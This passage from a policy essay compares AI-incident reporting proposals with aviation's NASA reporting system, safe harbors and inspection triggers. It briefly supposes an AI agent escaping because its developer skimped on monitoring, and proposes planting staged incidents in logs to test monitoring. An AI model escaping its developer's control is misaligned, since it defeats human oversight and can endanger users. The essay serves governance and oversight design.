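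Other evidence in the review favors strict reporting duties. By one estimate, manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database because the law requires them to. When states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies didn't report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

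So companies don't always stop reporting when a report has consequences. But these findings concern duties to report single events, so they can't show what companies do when each report adds to a running count. That hasn't been tested under any AI law either.

### Fifty years of aviation reports

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

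The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting program the following year. On its original reporting form, the FAA promised not to take disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. It soon handed the program to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines or pilots. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from a pilots' association, quotes the FAA's explanation that its own enforcement role would discourage trust in the program. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened under NASA in April 1976.

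The FAA came to think that such broad immunity was getting in the way of enforcement, and the protection is now more limited. Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude and a controller tells the FAA. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

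- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she reported the event to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

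The words "should have" make this deadline harder to delay than California's, which runs from an undefined "discovery". NASA time-stamps the slip that identifies the reporter, returns it to them and ordinarily keeps no copy. The pilot can therefore prove that a report exists, but the FAA can't find out from NASA who filed it. The FAA may still act on what it learns from other sources, such as the air traffic controller. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA forwards them with the names attached.

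Reports to the system averaged about 400 a month in its early days and now generally exceed 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts based on them. NASA also says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits crews to essential duties during critical phases of flight.

The effect on safety is much less certain. NASA describes the number of accidents prevented as "unknowable". The totals also don't show how many people would have reported without the waiver. AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* says pilots sometimes file purely out of concern for safety and sometimes to gain immunity.

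In aviation, a rise in reports isn't necessarily treated as proof of rising danger. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* describes how NASA welcomed a surge in reports to its safety reporting system in 2023, when it expected 52% more than in 2020. Some of that growth must have come from the recovery in air travel after the pandemic. Falling numbers are just as ambiguous. *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from the charter-flight safety group ACSF, says monthly reports to a similar program fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. It suggests that seasonal effects or better safety could explain the drop, but also that members may have been reporting less. A regulator that used such totals to choose which airlines to inspect would sometimes penalize the ones whose staff trusted the reporting system most.

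Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined NASA's railroad version of the model, and that some later left because they thought it ineffective. They doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines have, because the developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. The AI industry also has almost no labor unions, which help run another of the FAA's voluntary programs.

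### Safe harbors for AI developers

A safe harbor legally protects companies that meet stated conditions. In a September 2026 brief, GovAI proposed that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting by AI developers. The brief also proposed making near misses reportable, which would make protection more important because developers would have many more events to report, and each could count against them. A pilot makes sense because the right discount depends on p and C, and nobody has good estimates of either for AI incidents.

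IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier suggested protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested a kind of bond, which a developer would pay in advance and get back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. Losing the rest would add to F, the cost of being caught, without anyone having to win a fine in court, though someone would still have to discover the bad faith.

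Even if a regulator's safe harbor waives every penalty, C stays high when victims can obtain a report and use it in a lawsuit. Wei and Heim note that companies worried about litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave investigators with less evidence. Barring the report from use in court would reduce that worry, but it might make it harder for victims to prove what happened to them.

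### Changing what triggers an inspection

Regulators could also stop counting every report toward tighter oversight, for example by separating reports meant for learning from those meant for enforcement. Wei and Heim find that a reporting system rarely serves both purposes well, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Developers could report near misses to a technical body without enforcement powers, and serious incidents to the regulator.

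Companies already have their own way to learn about safety problems. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other developers share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but says it is unclear how they use the agreement.

With two channels, a developer might send a serious incident to the one without consequences and claim to have reported it. The FAA prevents this by requiring companies to file every mandatory report even if they have used the other channel. It also has a separate program for companies that disclose their own violations, but AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* explains that a manufacturer that fails to report a defect as required can't expect immunity for disclosing the failure later.

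Another option is to trigger inspections when a developer conceals an incident or lets the same failure happen again. Promptly reporting a new incident would then cost the developer perhaps $500,000 in staff time. In the example above, staying silent costs about $3 million even at a 10% chance of discovery, so the developer would report. The FAA's five-year condition works somewhat like this, because a pilot with a recent violation loses the waiver. The NRC followed similar reasoning when it stopped counting certain problems that nuclear plants find on their own.

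But the developer would then have a reason to describe every incident as a new kind of failure. A company with ten unrelated failures might also never trigger an inspection, although ten failures suggest that something is badly wrong. And a developer that never reads its logs isn't concealing the incidents recorded there, because it doesn't know about them. The rule would need the FAA's "should have been aware" standard, as well as an inspection after any severe incident, even if the developer reported it promptly.

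Adjusting the count deals with the developer that doesn't look. Dividing incidents by the number of tasks corrects for use, with the drawback that trivial tasks lower the rate. To correct for monitoring effort, an evaluator could plant staged incidents in a developer's logs and see how many its staff notice:

adjusted count = incidents found / share of planted incidents noticed

Suppose the first developer finds four real incidents and 16 of 20 planted ones, while the second finds one real incident and four of 20 planted ones. Dividing each developer's real incidents by the share of planted ones it found gives both an adjusted count of five, so the second no longer looks safer for searching less carefully.

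This estimate is rough, because noticing four out of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 6% to 44%. The second developer's adjusted count could therefore be as low as two or as high as 17. The adjustment also makes that developer more reluctant to report, because each incident it reports adds five to its adjusted count. If it reports none, its adjusted count is zero, however poor its monitoring is.

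The planted incidents would work better as a separate test of monitoring, with an inspection for any developer that misses too many. The model rule could then leave new, promptly reported events out of the count that triggers inspections unless they were severe, while still giving the agency access to the logs. A single concealed event would trigger an inspection. Developers would have less reason to hide what they found, and they couldn't avoid scrutiny by not looking for incidents.

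### The price of immunity and secrecy

Developers could also game immunity. A developer that expects a journalist or a victim to expose an incident could rush to report it first and escape the penalty. It could also file vague reports about everything and later claim protection for whatever turned out to matter. A short deadline and a shrinking discount help with the first problem. To address the second, immunity could cover only the facts the developer disclosed.

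Deciding which violations were inadvertent is harder. A pilot who misreads an altitude has plainly made a mistake. If an AI agent escapes because the developer saved money on monitoring, the developer didn't intend the escape but did choose the weak monitoring. A safe harbor that covered every unintended incident would protect that choice too. A developer that knew about the weakness and didn't fix it should lose its protection.

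Confidentiality makes all of this harder for outsiders to check. ASRS publishes reports without identifying details, and NASA doesn't verify them, according to its *ASRS Database Online* page. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, an engineering paper, describes the limits imposed by immunity and confidentiality as a major obstacle to improving the system's safety alerts. Companies can also use secrecy to protect themselves. Wei and Heim point to manufacturers that used confidential settlements and court orders to hide product defects from the public.

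Anonymity would be difficult in AI. ASRS can replace an airport's name with "ZZZ" because thousands of airports could fit the description. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of an escaped agent might identify the developer even without its name. Removing enough detail to hide the company might make the account useless to everyone else.

A time limit on confidentiality may be a better compromise. Investigators and independent evaluators would see the full report immediately, other developers would get the technical warning within days, and the public would get the company's name and a redacted account after, say, six months. Some developers would still stay silent to avoid the eventual publicity. People who used the model in the meantime also wouldn't know which company had the problem, and six months would be too long to wait if the incident had put them in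 danger.
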